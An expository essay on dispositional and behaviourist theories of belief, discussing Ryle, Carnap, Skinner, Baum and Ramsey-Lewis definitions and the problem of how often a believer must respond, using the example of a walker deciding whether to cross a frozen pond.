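# Belief as a set of response dispositions, and the problem of the response-probability cutoff

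## What does it mean to call belief a disposition?

Dispositional accounts of belief are theories in the philosophy of mind on which believing something is being ready to respond in certain ways. Someone who believes that the shop shuts at six will say so when a neighbour asks, will hurry at ten to six, and will be surprised to find the lights on at seven. For a dispositional theorist, the readiness to give these responses is all there is to the belief, though most people would call the responses signs of it. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, writes that to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. The difficulty is specifying which behaviour is appropriate, and in which circumstances.

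### Belief as an attitude

In ordinary English, people say "I believe" both to hedge ("I believe the train leaves at nine") and to declare a strong, faith-like conviction, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists both uses. Philosophers instead use "belief" for the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives everyday examples, such as the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Belief in this sense is all-or-nothing, so a person either believes a claim or doesn't. If she doesn't, she may believe the opposite, have suspended judgement, or never have thought about the matter.

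She believes a *proposition*, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. Belief is one of many attitudes people can take to the same proposition.

Suppose a walker passes a frozen pond on her way to work, and cutting straight across it would save her several minutes. She might hope that the ice will bear her weight, doubt it, wonder about it, or believe it. It seems that there should be an answer to whether she believes it, and a dispositional account should be able to supply that answer from facts about how she would respond.

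Suppose she stops on the bank, looks at the ice and thinks "that'll hold". At that moment her belief is *occurrent*, meaning it is in her mind. That night she is asleep and thinking about nothing, yet it would be strange to deny that she still believes it. Philosophers call the belief she has while asleep a *standing* or *dispositional* belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with the statement that Corina runs a six-minute mile, which can be true while Corina is in bed, but only if there are conditions under which she would run one.

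A person would also accept at once some claims they have never considered. The Open Encyclopedia's example is that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States. Some writers call these *tacit* beliefs.

The phrase "dispositional belief" can be confusing, because someone can accept that there are dispositional beliefs without accepting that belief *is* a disposition. Nearly everyone agrees that people have beliefs while asleep, including philosophers who think a belief is a sentence-like item stored in memory. A strict dispositional theorist worries instead about whether occurrent beliefs are beliefs. If believing is being ready to respond, then the passing thought "that'll hold" is one of the responses, so it expresses the belief but is not the belief itself.

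### What a disposition is

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can have the tendency even when it isn't responding. Salt, for example, is soluble in water. Contact with water is the *stimulus condition*, the circumstance in which the solubility would show, and dissolving is the *manifestation*, the response that shows it. Salt in a dry cupboard is soluble even if it never touches water, just as a wine glass is fragile even if it is handled carefully for years and doesn't break.

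A disposition isn't an event, even a hidden one. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, the book that did most to make dispositions central to the philosophy of mind, gives the example of a clown who trips on purpose. The audience applauds his skill, but a camera would record the same tumble from a clumsy man. Ryle argues that the camera doesn't record the skill because the skill is a disposition, not a second performance inside the clown's head. He writes that a disposition is "of the wrong logical type to be seen or unseen", much as the habit of talking loudly is itself neither loud nor quiet.

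That explains what a disposition is not. Stating what it is turns out to be harder than it looks, and the obvious attempt fails.

### Why "if tested, it responds" is not enough

The obvious way to define solubility is with a conditional: a thing is soluble when, at all times, if it is in water, it dissolves. What this definition implies depends on how we read the "if". Elementary logic standardly treats "if A then B" as a *material conditional*, which is false only when A is true and B is false. It is therefore true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true.

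Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, showed in *Testability and Meaning* (1936) what this does to the definition. Write W(x, t) for "x is in water at time t" and D(x, t) for "x dissolves at time t". The proposed definition is then:

x is soluble = for every time t, W(x, t) ⊃ D(x, t)

where ⊃ is the material conditional. Now take a wooden match that burnt up completely yesterday and never once touched water. W is false of the match at every time. The conditional is therefore true at every time, and the match comes out soluble. It was made of wood. Worse, if "insoluble" means that whenever a thing is in water it fails to dissolve, the match satisfies that definition too, for the same empty reason.

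The same problem arises for belief. Suppose we say that the walker believes the ice will hold her if and only if she says yes whenever anyone asks her. If nobody ever asks, then by this definition she believes it. By a matching definition with "no" in place of "yes", she also believes that it won't hold her. Anyone who has never heard of the pond, and is never asked about the ice, would also have both beliefs.

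Carnap's remedy was to give up on a definition and settle for what he called a *reduction sentence*:

for every x and t, W(x, t) ⊃ (x is soluble ≡ D(x, t))

If a thing is in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule classifies tested things correctly but doesn't determine whether untested things are soluble. Carnap accepted that consequence and proposed to narrow the gap by adding laws, such as the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both not. Since other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, this law implies that a wooden match that was never in water was insoluble too. The solubility of a substance remains undetermined if no sample of it has ever been in water.

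That is acceptable for salt and matches, but it seems unacceptable for belief. Most of a person's beliefs are never tested, and no law about people is as dependable as the one about samples of a substance. We can't infer from other commuters' trust in the ice that the walker trusts it too.

Later philosophers mostly read the "if" as a *counterfactual* instead, a claim about what would happen. On this reading, salt is soluble because it would dissolve if it were in water, and the match was not soluble because it would have stayed whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. O. Quine all endorsed this simple conditional analysis. It handles the untested cases but has counterexamples of its own, two of which also apply to belief.

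A fragile glass in good packing material won't break if struck. The counterfactual "if it were struck, it would break" is therefore false, yet the glass seems as fragile as ever. The packing masks the disposition. In the same way, a walker may be quite sure the ice will hold and still not step onto it because a nervous friend is holding her sleeve.

The other is C. B. Martin's dead electrical wire, attached to a device that makes the wire live the instant a conductor is about to touch it. The wire *would* conduct if touched, but only because the test creates the property it was meant to detect. A question can likewise create the belief it is meant to detect. Someone who is asked whether thirteen spiders have more than a hundred legs between them will say yes after a moment. It doesn't follow that she believed it beforehand, since she may have worked it out only because she was asked.

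Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem such cases are. In a response that bears directly on belief, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to respond in a type of situation if it would respond in a *suitable proportion* of the fully specific situations of that type. The packed glass still counts as fragile, since there are plenty of ways of striking it, most of them without packing, that would break it. The proposal also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, which a plain yes-or-no conditional cannot do. However, there are infinitely many specific situations, some surely ought to count more than others, and nobody has a convincing way to compare the totals. The proposal also doesn't specify what proportion is suitable, which Manley and Wasserman leave partly to context.

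### One track or many

Philosophers call a disposition *single-track* if it pairs one stimulus condition with one manifestation, as solubility does. A *multi-track* disposition has many kinds of manifestation under many kinds of condition. Fragility is a plausible example, since a fragile thing may break when someone strikes, twists or shakes it. An electron's charge is a clearer example because it disposes the electron to undergo a different force at each distance from another charge, so no finite list of condition and manifestation pairs would cover it.

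Some dispositions only look multi-track. Poison kills people, dogs and birds, but "poisonous" usually means poisonous to a particular kind of creature, so being poisonous to humans and being poisonous to dogs are different dispositions. The metaphysician E. J. Lowe denied that any disposition is multi-track, but most other metaphysicians disagree.

If belief is a disposition, it is surely a multi-track one. The walker's belief might show in a step onto the ice, a word to a child, or a start of alarm when the ice creaks. The idea of a multi-track disposition goes back at least to Ryle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites *The Concept of Mind* for it.

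Daniel Dennett's *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* compares belief to a bank balance. If you have three hundred pounds in an account, an indefinitely large system of if-then statements is true of you. For example, if you try to withdraw two hundred pounds, the withdrawal will go through, and if you try to pay someone four hundred, the payment won't. Dennett remarks that someone can be a financial genius and have no idea what machinery the bank uses to keep these statements true.

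*Dispositionalism* is the view that believing a proposition is just having certain dispositions. *Representationalism* holds that belief also requires an internal representation with that content, playing the right role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Nobody knows what is inside him, but it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Now suppose that he has no inner sentences or stored symbols, and perhaps not even a brain. A dispositionalist says that he still believes it, because he has all the right dispositions. A representationalist, who can draw on arguments from the structure of thought, says that he only seems to. A milder dispositionalist can accept that perhaps no creature could behave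 like Rudolfo without representations, but hold that they matter only because they sustain the pattern of behaviour. Rudolfo is an easy case in one respect, because his dispositions match a human believer's across the board, while the walker's may not.

### Three numbers to keep apart

So far the walker either believes something or doesn't, but people are also more or less confident. A *credence* is a degree of belief, usually given as a number from 0 (certain that it's false) to 1 (certain that it's true). On a standard betting account, the walker's credence in a proposition is the most she would pay for a ticket worth one dollar if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. (Some theorists prefer the most she *should* pay.) If she thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, the ticket is worth 75 cents to her, and her credence that it is open is 0.75. Philosophers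 dispute whether a high enough credence amounts to outright belief.

A *response probability* is the chance that a subject gives a certain response under stated conditions, and it can change with those conditions. The walker may be far more likely to cross when she is late than when she has time to spare. The stated conditions also leave out a good deal, such as the light or her mood, so a probability of 0.7 may reflect a mixture of mornings when she was bound to cross and mornings when she was bound not to.

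A *response frequency* is the observed share of trials on which the response occurred. It is often weak evidence about the response probability. Suppose the walker crosses on seven of ten icy mornings, a frequency of 0.7. If the mornings are independent, the chance of exactly seven crossings is about 21 per cent when the true probability is 0.6 and about 20 per cent when it is 0.8, so ten mornings barely help to tell the two apart.

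Credence and response probability are different quantities, although both lie between 0 and 1 and both seem to measure something like strength of belief. Suppose the walker's credence that the ice will bear her is 0.9. She may walk round the pond every morning because saving a few minutes does not justify a one-in-ten chance of falling through, so her probability of crossing is close to 0. With the same credence, she says yes every time she is asked whether the ice would *probably* hold, so her probability of giving that answer is close to 1.

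### Two difficulties

An analysis of the walker's belief in terms of her responses has to specify which responses count. Stepping onto the ice seems the best candidate, but a believer who dislikes cold water may stay off it, and someone who doubts the ice may cross because a dog has fallen in. It is also easy to say yes when asked whether the ice will hold, and she may do so just to reassure a child. Each response seems to need a qualification about what else she wants and thinks, and it isn't obvious that the qualifications ever end.

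A dispositional account of belief also has to specify how often the responses must occur. Salt dissolves reliably in water, but people's responses vary. A walker may cross the ice on most mornings and refuse on others, with no change in the ice or in anything she could name. If believers need not respond every time, there should be some probability of responding that is high enough for belief, but it is hard to see why 0.7 would be enough and 0.69 too low.

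## Which responses have behaviourists and dispositionalists said belief consists in?

Philosophers who treat belief as a readiness to respond have written a lot about which responses count but very little about how often a believer must give them. Several hold that a believer acts as if the proposition were true. Rudolf Carnap started from speech instead, and Gilbert Ryle added feelings and imaginings to action and speech. The psychologist B. F. Skinner made a probability part of his definition of belief.

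*Analytical behaviourism* is the view that we can translate statements about the mind into statements about behaviour and dispositions to behave. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone arrives on time for a 2pm dental appointment. An analytical behaviourist says that this person's belief that he has an appointment is a family of tendencies rather than a property of a non-physical mental substance. A dispositionalist can agree that the belief is a family of tendencies without claiming that such a translation is possible, and can include tendencies to think and feel. In *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, Owens (2014) complains that philosophers have long failed to distinguish the two positions, so when behaviourism failed they assumed dispositionalism had too.

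### Acting as if it were true

The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite gave an early version in *The Nature of Believing* (1932–33). He held that someone believes a proposition when she entertains it, or has it in mind, and is disposed to act as if it were true. The walker at the frozen pond can entertain the thought that the ice will hold while she hopes it, doubts it or merely wonders about it. For Braithwaite, she believes it only if she is also disposed to act as if the ice will hold.

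For Braithwaite, what counts as acting as if the ice will hold depends on the person's circumstances and needs, so the same belief leads to different behaviour in people who want different things. If the walker wants to get to work early and dry, she crosses the ice, but if she wants a cold swim, she looks for another pond.

Braithwaite was a behaviourist only about the disposition half of his account. He treated entertaining a proposition as a mental act and didn't try to reduce it to behaviour. The walker isn't entertaining the proposition while she is asleep, so the disposition alone has to account for her belief overnight. Neither half of the account involves probability.

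The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus kept the disposition to act but dropped the requirement that believers entertain what they believe. In *Some Revisionary Proposals about Belief and Believing* (1990), she proposes that someone believes something if and only if, in the right circumstances, they are disposed to act as if a certain state of affairs obtained. The circumstances include the believer's desires and needs. A state of affairs is a way for things to be, such as the ice being thick, and isn't made of words, so a believer doesn't need a language. If a thirsty man and his dog see a mirage in the desert and both hurry towards it, Marcus accepts that both believe there is water ahead.

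Marcus still counts speech, but only as one response among others. If the walker sincerely says that the ice will hold but never goes near it, however late she is, her saying so doesn't settle whether she believes it.

Braithwaite and Marcus both mention needs or desires in explaining belief, but neither says what a desire is. Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) defines belief and desire together. On his definition, a person believes a proposition if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if that proposition and her other beliefs were true. She desires something if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if her beliefs were true.

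Stalnaker's two definitions have to be applied together. Stepping onto the pond would tend to get the walker to work early and dry in a world where the ice holds, and to soak her in a world where it breaks. If she wants to be early and dry, her readiness to step out is a readiness to do what would satisfy her in the first world, so she believes that the ice will hold. But the same readiness fits someone who wants to be soaked and believes that the ice will break. The definitions alone don't determine which description is correct, so Stalnaker adds a condition about where beliefs come from. Roughly, under suitable conditions the believer is in her state because the world is as she believes it to be. The walker's state counts as a belief about thick ice partly because thick ice tends to produce it.

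The word "tend" in Stalnaker's definition describes how likely an action is to bring about what the person wants. The definition doesn't mention how likely she is to act.

### Saying yes to a sentence

In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), Carnap asked what makes a sentence like "John believes that the ice will hold" true. One could read John a long list of sentences and ask him to say yes, no or "I don't know" to each. On Carnap's analysis, John believes that the ice will hold if he is disposed to respond affirmatively to some sentence, in some language, that suitably matches "the ice will hold". Carnap allows any language so that a German speaker who would say yes only to "Das Eis hält" can have the same belief.

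Carnap found it hard to say what "suitably matches" should mean. He required the two sentences to be *intensionally isomorphic*, meaning that they are built up in the same way from parts that match in meaning one by one. Logical equivalence, where logic alone guarantees that two sentences are both true or both false, is too weak a requirement because all logical truths are equivalent to one another. John may say yes at once to "either it is raining or it isn't" and shrug at a page-long theorem that is also a logical truth. Under Carnap's requirement, the German sentence still matches, but the theorem doesn't match the remark about rain.

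In Carnap's analysis, the stimulus is a sentence and the response is a yes, with no probability specified. Carnap later gave this analysis up, but it remains the neatest example of an account that picks out one kind of response. It also shows how far his earlier work on disposition terms can help explain belief.

That earlier work replaced definitions of terms like "soluble" with reduction sentences, which say how to apply a term once a test condition is met. Carnap used solubility as his example, but we can write a reduction sentence for the walker in the same form. Let A(x, t) mean that someone asks x at time t whether the ice will hold, let Y(x, t) mean that x says yes at t, and let B(x, t) mean that x believes at t that the ice will hold. Then:

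for every x and t, A(x, t) ⊃ (B(x, t) ≡ Y(x, t))

If a neighbour asks the walker at ten past eight whether the ice will hold, it follows that she believes it at that moment if she says yes, and doesn't believe it if she doesn't say yes. If nobody asks, the antecedent is false, so the conditional is true whether or not she believes that the ice will hold.

Carnap calls the untested cases a "region of indeterminateness". For the walker, this region covers nearly her whole life. It includes the hours when she is asleep and the moment when she strides across the pond alone, with nobody asking her anything.

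Carnap's formula also suits belief less well than solubility, because people change their minds. The formula gives "soluble" no time index, so a lump of sugar that dissolves once counts as soluble for good. B needs a time index, and the walker's yes at ten past eight doesn't settle what she believes at twenty past unless someone adds a law about how long such beliefs last.

The formula also treats "I suppose so" as a failure to believe, which seems harsh. Carnap's more general device, a *reduction pair*, avoids this by giving separate conditions for applying the term and for withholding it. With N(x, t) for "x says no at t", the pair is:

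A(x, t) ⊃ (Y(x, t) ⊃ B(x, t))

A(x, t) ⊃ (N(x, t) ⊃ ¬B(x, t))

Answering yes or no still shows whether she believes it. But if she says "I suppose so", neither sentence applies, and whether she believes it is left undecided even though someone has asked her.

What about crossing the pond? Carnap expected most scientific terms to need several reduction sentences, one for each method of testing. A physicist can measure an electric current by the heat in the wire, by the deflection of a magnetic needle or by the silver that separates out of a solution. We can likewise add a second sentence for the walker. Let W(x, t) mean that x wants to get across quickly and has no other reason to stay off the ice, and let S(x, t) mean that x steps onto it:

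for every x and t, W(x, t) ⊃ (B(x, t) ≡ S(x, t))

Now her solitary crossing counts, and the region of indeterminateness shrinks. But while one two-way reduction sentence only sets a convention for using a word, two together make a factual claim. Our two sentences imply that Y ≡ S whenever A and W both hold, which means that a person asked on the bank says yes if and only if she then steps out. The corresponding claim about currents is true, since the needle and the silver give the same result. The claim about people looks doubtful. If the walker says yes to please a child and then takes the path, the sentences together imply that she believes the ice will hold and also that she doesn't.

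Carnap also points out that we generally can't eliminate a term introduced by reduction sentences. We can't rewrite every sentence that contains "believes" as a sentence about questions, answers and steps. Reduction sentences therefore don't provide the translation an analytical behaviourist wants, even though every test in the list is a test of behaviour.

### Speech, action and feeling together

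Ryle did not think that any one response or test could settle what a person believes. His best-known example in *The Concept of Mind* is a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin. She will readily say so to herself and to others, agree with people who say the same, argue with people who deny it, and draw conclusions from it. She will also skate with care, warn people, shudder, and picture accidents. Ryle offered these responses only as samples, because he thought such a disposition can show itself in indefinitely varied ways.

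For Ryle, to say that a skater believes the ice is thin is to license the hearer to infer that she will keep near the bank, or object if her brother suggests a race. The statement doesn't report a hidden event that causes this behaviour.

Ryle also classed belief as a tendency rather than a capacity. Someone with a capacity can do a thing, while someone with a tendency does it with some regularity when the occasion arises. This is the closest Ryle comes to a response probability, but he gives no figure. "With some regularity" could describe a skater who is careful on nine outings in ten or one who is careful every time.

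Owens quotes Ryle's prediction that critics would "undoubtedly, and harmlessly" label him a behaviourist, and replies that the label did real harm. Dispositionalism amounts to behaviourism, Owens argues, only if behavioural dispositions are the only ones that bear on what a person believes. Dispositions to reason in certain ways and to have certain conscious experiences might matter too. Ryle's skater example supports Owens's reading, because Ryle includes her picturing an accident, which an onlooker cannot see, as well as her braking.

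W. V. O. Quine and J. S. Ullian's textbook *The Web of Belief* (1970) describes believing as a disposition to respond in certain ways when the issue comes up, rather than as an activity. Someone who believes that Hannibal crossed the Alps is disposed, among other things, to say yes when asked whether he did. Someone who believes that frozen food will thaw on the table is disposed, among other things, to leave it there only if she wants it thawed.

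Hardly anything a person does in an ordinary week depends on Hannibal's route, so the belief about him shows mainly in talk. The belief about frozen food shows in what a person does in the kitchen, and a cook might have it for years without putting it into words. The relevant response thus depends on what the belief is about, which is a problem for any attempt to pick one kind of response for all beliefs. Quine and Ullian don't attempt this. They include "among other things" in both of their examples but never say what the other things are.

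### Skinner's response strength

Skinner was trying to predict behaviour, so the likelihood of a response mattered a good deal. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), he tries to explain speech with the concepts he had developed for other learned behaviour. His basic unit is the *operant*, a kind of behaviour that acts on the environment, together with the conditions that control it. Cigarette smoking is an operant. A response, in the strict sense, is a single instance, such as a man's smoking a cigarette between 2:00 and 2:10 yesterday.

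An operant is effectively a disposition. People have thousands of verbal operants that they aren't using at any given moment, and Skinner thinks asking where they are is as silly as asking where a knee-jerk is when the doctor isn't tapping the knee.

Skinner calls the probability that an operant will occur under specified circumstances its *strength*. For any response, he wants to study "the probability that it will occur at a given time," not its occurrence. Nobody can observe a probability directly, so he lists several kinds of evidence for it.

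The simplest evidence that a response is strong is that it occurs at all. Its occurrence is better evidence when circumstances discourage it. A scientist who keeps talking about work through a thrilling football game must have very strong operants on the subject. The same is true of someone who picks out her own name in a noisy room.

A response either occurs or doesn't, but strength comes in degrees, so Skinner also looks at how energetic the response is. A long, loud "NO!" suggests a strong operant and a timid "No" a weak one. He says that energy isn't the same as strength, and concedes in a footnote that the two may vary together only in people whom others have rewarded for answering energetically.

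Speed is another sign, because people tend to be quick with answers they are strongly inclined to give. Skinner describes a thirteen-month-old child who had learnt to say "light". When shown a light and asked what it was, the child said nothing for a full minute, turned away to play with a toy, and then said the word clearly. Repetition is also evidence, as when a person says "No! No! No!" instead of saying it once.

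Skinner admits that these signs often don't rise and fall together, as they should if they all measured strength. A pupil who has memorised an answer badly may give it late, because it is weak, but loudly, because the silence has become unpleasant. People also raise their voices and repeat themselves for a listener who is hard of hearing, so the walker may say "Yes, YES, it'll hold!" emphatically only because her neighbour is deaf.

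Skinner calls the probability of responding "a difficult datum" and uses the frequency of the response as a practical measure (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10*, 2022).

When Skinner turns from speakers to listeners, he proposes to define belief as the strength of a response. A person's belief that there is cheese in the icebox, he writes, is "a function of, or identical with" how strongly she tends to go and get some when hungry, other things being equal. Her belief that a solid table stands in front of her likewise varies with how ready she is to reach for it or put things on it. Half an hour in a house of mirrors may weaken her belief about the table, and finding the icebox empty will quickly destroy her belief about the cheese.

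The same definition covers trust in what people say. According to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior* (2025), believing a speaker depends on, or is the same as, "our tendency to act upon the verbal stimuli which he provides". In Skinner's example, when a cook calls "Dinner!", the listener may walk to the table and may also salivate, a response that none of the philosophers counted. If the cook has burnt the meat and calls in a faint, hesitant voice, the listener walks more slowly and with a drier mouth. The listener's belief in the cook is the strength of either reaction.

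Such beliefs grow stronger with success, so if acting on a person's word has always worked out, the tendency to act on it will be strong. Skinner thinks that salesmen and therapists exploit this. A therapist may begin with obviously true remarks, which reward the listener for responding to them, and later get a strong reaction to a remark that would otherwise have had little effect.

Hunger plays the same role in the cheese example as needs and desires do for Braithwaite and Marcus, but Skinner hopes to describe it without mentioning the mind. He treats wanting something as a state of deprivation, which an experimenter can bring about by withholding that thing. If this works in general, the right-hand side of the definition contains no mental terms. But it still contains "other things being equal", and he doesn't say which things these are.

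The phrase "a function of, or identical with" covers two different claims, and Skinner seems not to mind which one readers choose. If belief is identical with the tendency to act, he has reduced it to behaviour. But if belief is only a function of that tendency, it may be something further that varies with it, just as the distance a stone has fallen is a function of how long it has been falling but isn't itself a time.

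Skinner also sets no level of strength at which belief begins. The tendency to go to the icebox can be strong or weak, and so can the belief. A belief doesn't have a single strength either, because the walker's probability of crossing can differ from her probability of saying yes to her neighbour, and Skinner gives no rule for combining the two into a strength for her belief that the ice will hold.

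Skinner's account does have an advantage over Carnap's use of a yes answer. For Skinner, the same words can belong to different operants, depending on what controls them. A chef who tells the restaurant's owner that dinner is ready is responding to the state of the food. A parent who says it to end a quarrel is responding to the quarrel, and the remark then works more like the order "Come and sit down". When the walker says yes to calm a frightened child, her answer is controlled by the child's distress rather than by the ice. Skinner can therefore refuse to count that yes towards her belief about the ice. But to do this he needs to know a good deal about her past, because the word sounds the same whatever controls it.

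### Patterns that take months

Some of Skinner's successors think that he was wrong to start from separate responses. William Baum calls Skinner's picture *molecular*, because it consists of brief responses and the rewards that immediately follow them. On Baum's own *molar* view, the units of behaviour are activities that extend over time. Baum (2018), in *Multiscale behavior analysis and molar behaviorism*, points out that a snapshot of a person holding an open book is almost no evidence of what she is doing. She may be reading, hunting for a quotation or pretending to read, and to find out we have to watch what comes before and after.

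Baum's main example is Tom, a divorced man who declines an invitation to his son's wedding because his ex-wife will be there. Nothing pleasant follows immediately, so it is hard to see what reward could have strengthened the refusal. Baum says we should look at a longer stretch of Tom's life. Tom also turns down other invitations and keeps away from places where she might be. The refusal is part of an extended pattern of avoidance that, as a whole, makes meeting her less likely.

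The quantity that interests a molar behaviourist is therefore how a creature divides its time and effort among activities. Richard Herrnstein's *matching relation*, which Baum generalises, says that with two options

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the rates of responding on each option and r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each pays out. A pigeon that gets thirty bits of food an hour from one key and ten from another should make about three quarters of its pecks on the first. Both sides of the equation describe what happens over a whole session, and neither describes what the pigeon is about to do. Baum (2026), in *Behavior, Process, and Evolution in the Multiscale Molar Paradigm*, goes further and says that his view needs no hypothetical construct "such as 'strength'", which removes the very thing that Skinner used to define belief.

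Howard Rachlin applied this way of thinking to the mind and called it *teleological behaviourism*. He distinguishes the study of how a particular act comes about, where he places Skinner's psychology, from the study of what the act is for. In the second approach, a mental term gets its meaning from the goals and patterns of a creature's overt behaviour over time. Believing and desiring are such patterns. When a man rides the bus home, his act belongs to two of them, his desire to get home and his belief that the bus will take him there.

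A pattern of behaviour can include long gaps. Someone who swims three times a week still swims at that rate while she is at her desk, because the rate covers the hours when she isn't swimming. Rachlin can therefore say that the walker believes the ice will hold her while she is asleep, without adding that she *would* step onto it if she woke. On his view, her belief is the whole winter's pattern of short cuts, late departures and remarks to neighbours, including the nights.

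This makes the molar view the most strictly behavioural of these views, though strictly speaking it isn't dispositional. On a dispositional account, the walker could have a belief that never shows, but on the molar view the pattern of behaviour has to occur. Baum also insists that only whole organisms behave, so on his view it makes no sense to say that a brain chooses or perceives. He excludes inanimate things for a similar reason, but allows that robots with artificial intelligence might be an exception if their interactions with the environment became too complex to predict from their programs.

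### The analyses compared

The accounts differ most over what may appear in the analysis besides behaviour, and few of them give probability any role.

| Account | Stimulus | Response | Does a probability enter? | Does it reduce belief to behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite | Occasions when it matters whether p is true, given one's needs | Acting as if p were true | No | In part: entertaining p stays mental |
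| Carnap, 1936 | A stated test condition | A stated test result | No | Only for cases that meet the condition |
| Carnap, 1947 | A sentence in some language | An affirmative response | No | It analyses belief sentences by a disposition to respond |
| Ryle | Indefinitely many situations | Speech, action, feeling, imagining | A tendency, with no figure | No, if feelings and imaginings count |
| Quine and Ullian | The issue comes up | Saying yes or acting suitably, "among other things" | No | They call it a disposition and offer no translation |
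| Stalnaker | Any choice, given one's desires and other beliefs | What would tend to satisfy the desires if p were true | Only in the results of the action | No: he defines belief and desire together |
| Marcus | Circumstances that include desires and needs | Acting as if a state of affairs obtained, with or without speech | No | No: desires remain |
| Skinner | Specified circumstances, including deprivation and other people's words | Any relevant response, reflexes included | Yes: strength is a probability | Yes, if belief is "identical with" the tendency |
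| Baum and Rachlin | An environment over a long period | An extended pattern of overt behaviour | Rates and shares of time instead | Yes |

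## Can the behaviours that make up a belief be listed?

The obvious way to test a dispositional account is to take one belief and write down every response that belongs to it. For the walker's belief that the ice will bear her, the dispositions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as typical of a believer make a reasonable start:

- If someone asks her whether the ice will bear her, she says yes.
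- If the ice gives way, she is surprised.
- If someone shows her that something else follows, such as that the ice would bear her small daughter, she agrees to that as well.
- If she is making plans, she relies on the ice, perhaps by leaving home five minutes later.

Each item on the list is false of some people who hold the belief. A walker won't say yes if she has lost her voice or wants to keep the short cut to herself. If she faints as the ice gives way, she has no time to be surprised. She may be too tired to follow the argument about her daughter, or she may leave home early because she likes the long way round.

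We can qualify the first line by adding that she hears the question, understands it, is able to speak and wants to give her true opinion. But she might still say no because she thinks the neighbour is pointing at the duck pond. We can add that she knows which pond he means, but then someone thinks of another exception. Her "true opinion" is also just what she believes, so the qualified line uses the notion of belief to explain belief.

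The list may therefore be both endless and circular. Endlessness alone is not a decisive objection. No finite list covers all the effects of an electron's charge, but a single equation gives the force at any distance. Nobody has such an equation for belief, and an analytical behaviourist couldn't use one if its variables had to include what the walker wants and what else she believes.

### The circularity objection

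The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the charge of circularity back at least to Roderick Chisholm's *Perceiving* (1957). In its example, someone who believes that it will rain is disposed to take an umbrella only if she also believes the umbrella will keep the water off and doesn't want to get wet.

Peter Geach made much the same point against Ryle in *Mental Acts*, published in the same year. His example is Samuel Johnson, who stood bareheaded in Uttoxeter market-place as a penance for having once disobeyed his father. Geach imagines that Johnson began by waiting there for a shower. Johnson would then have expected rain, but nobody could recognise standing about without a hat as the behaviour of a man who expects rain unless they knew he wanted to do penance.

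The argument runs as follows:

1. An analytical behaviourist has to describe the responses that make up a belief without using mental terms.
2. What a believer does depends on what else she believes and wants.
3. So a clause that is true of every believer has to mention other beliefs and desires.
4. Those beliefs and desires need clauses of their own, which will mention further beliefs and desires.

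The chain can quickly lead back to the belief it started with. The walker's belief that the ice will hold disposes her to cross only if she also believes that the path is longer, and her belief about the path disposes her to cross only if she believes that the ice will hold.

The premises are hard to reject. Skinner tried to avoid the second by replacing desires with states of deprivation. That may work for hunger, but there is no obvious deprivation behind Johnson's wish to do penance, and the account would still depend on his other beliefs. Marcus and Stalnaker both allow desires into their accounts, so they do not accept the first premise and avoid the objection. The objection therefore applies to people who want to explain belief in wholly non-mental terms.

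### Defining belief and desire together

We could keep that ambition by defining all the mental terms at once, since the circle appears because we define them one at a time. The method comes from *Theories*, an essay by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who died in 1930. David Lewis applied it to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

Carnap came to a similar method independently. *Carnap fizikalista hit-elméletei* (Ambrus, 2023), a Hungarian study of Carnap's theories of belief, describes a letter he wrote in 1958. Carnap had just learnt of Ramsey's essay from a paper by Carl Hempel. When he looked for the essay, he found that he already owned a copy with his own notes in the margins.

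Here is the method at work on one belief, one desire and one action. Let b stand for believing that the ice will hold, and d for wanting to get across quickly. Our miniature theory of the walker makes three claims:

- Seeing thick ice causes b.
- Being late causes d.
- b and d together cause her to step onto the ice, and neither does so alone.

Join the claims into one long sentence, T(b, d). Then replace the two mental terms with variables, and say that something fits:

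∃x ∃y T(x, y)

This is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*. It says that there are two states, x and y, such that seeing thick ice causes x, being late causes y, and x and y together, though neither alone, cause her to step onto the ice. The words "believes" and "wants" have gone. We can now define both of them:

⟨b, d⟩ = the only pair ⟨x, y⟩ such that T(x, y)

When the walker is in state x of that pair, she believes that the ice will hold, and when she is in state y, she wants to get across quickly. Suppose brain scientists discover that seeing thick ice puts her in brain state N₁, that being late puts her in N₂, that the two together make her legs move, and that no other pair of states does all this. Then N₁ is her belief and N₂ is her desire. According to Ambrus, Lewis holds that the mental terms refer to nothing if no pair fits or if several do.

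The definition isn't circular, because its right-hand side contains only variables and words for ice, lateness, stepping or causing. It does mention a desire, as it must according to the circularity objection, but only as the variable "y".

A serious version would need a much larger theory. Lewis proposed using the platitudes about the mind that everybody knows. One of Ambrus's examples is that someone who wants something, and believes she has to act a certain way to get it, acts that way. Like the lines in our list, that platitude has exceptions, so Lewis suggested requiring only that most of the platitudes be true.

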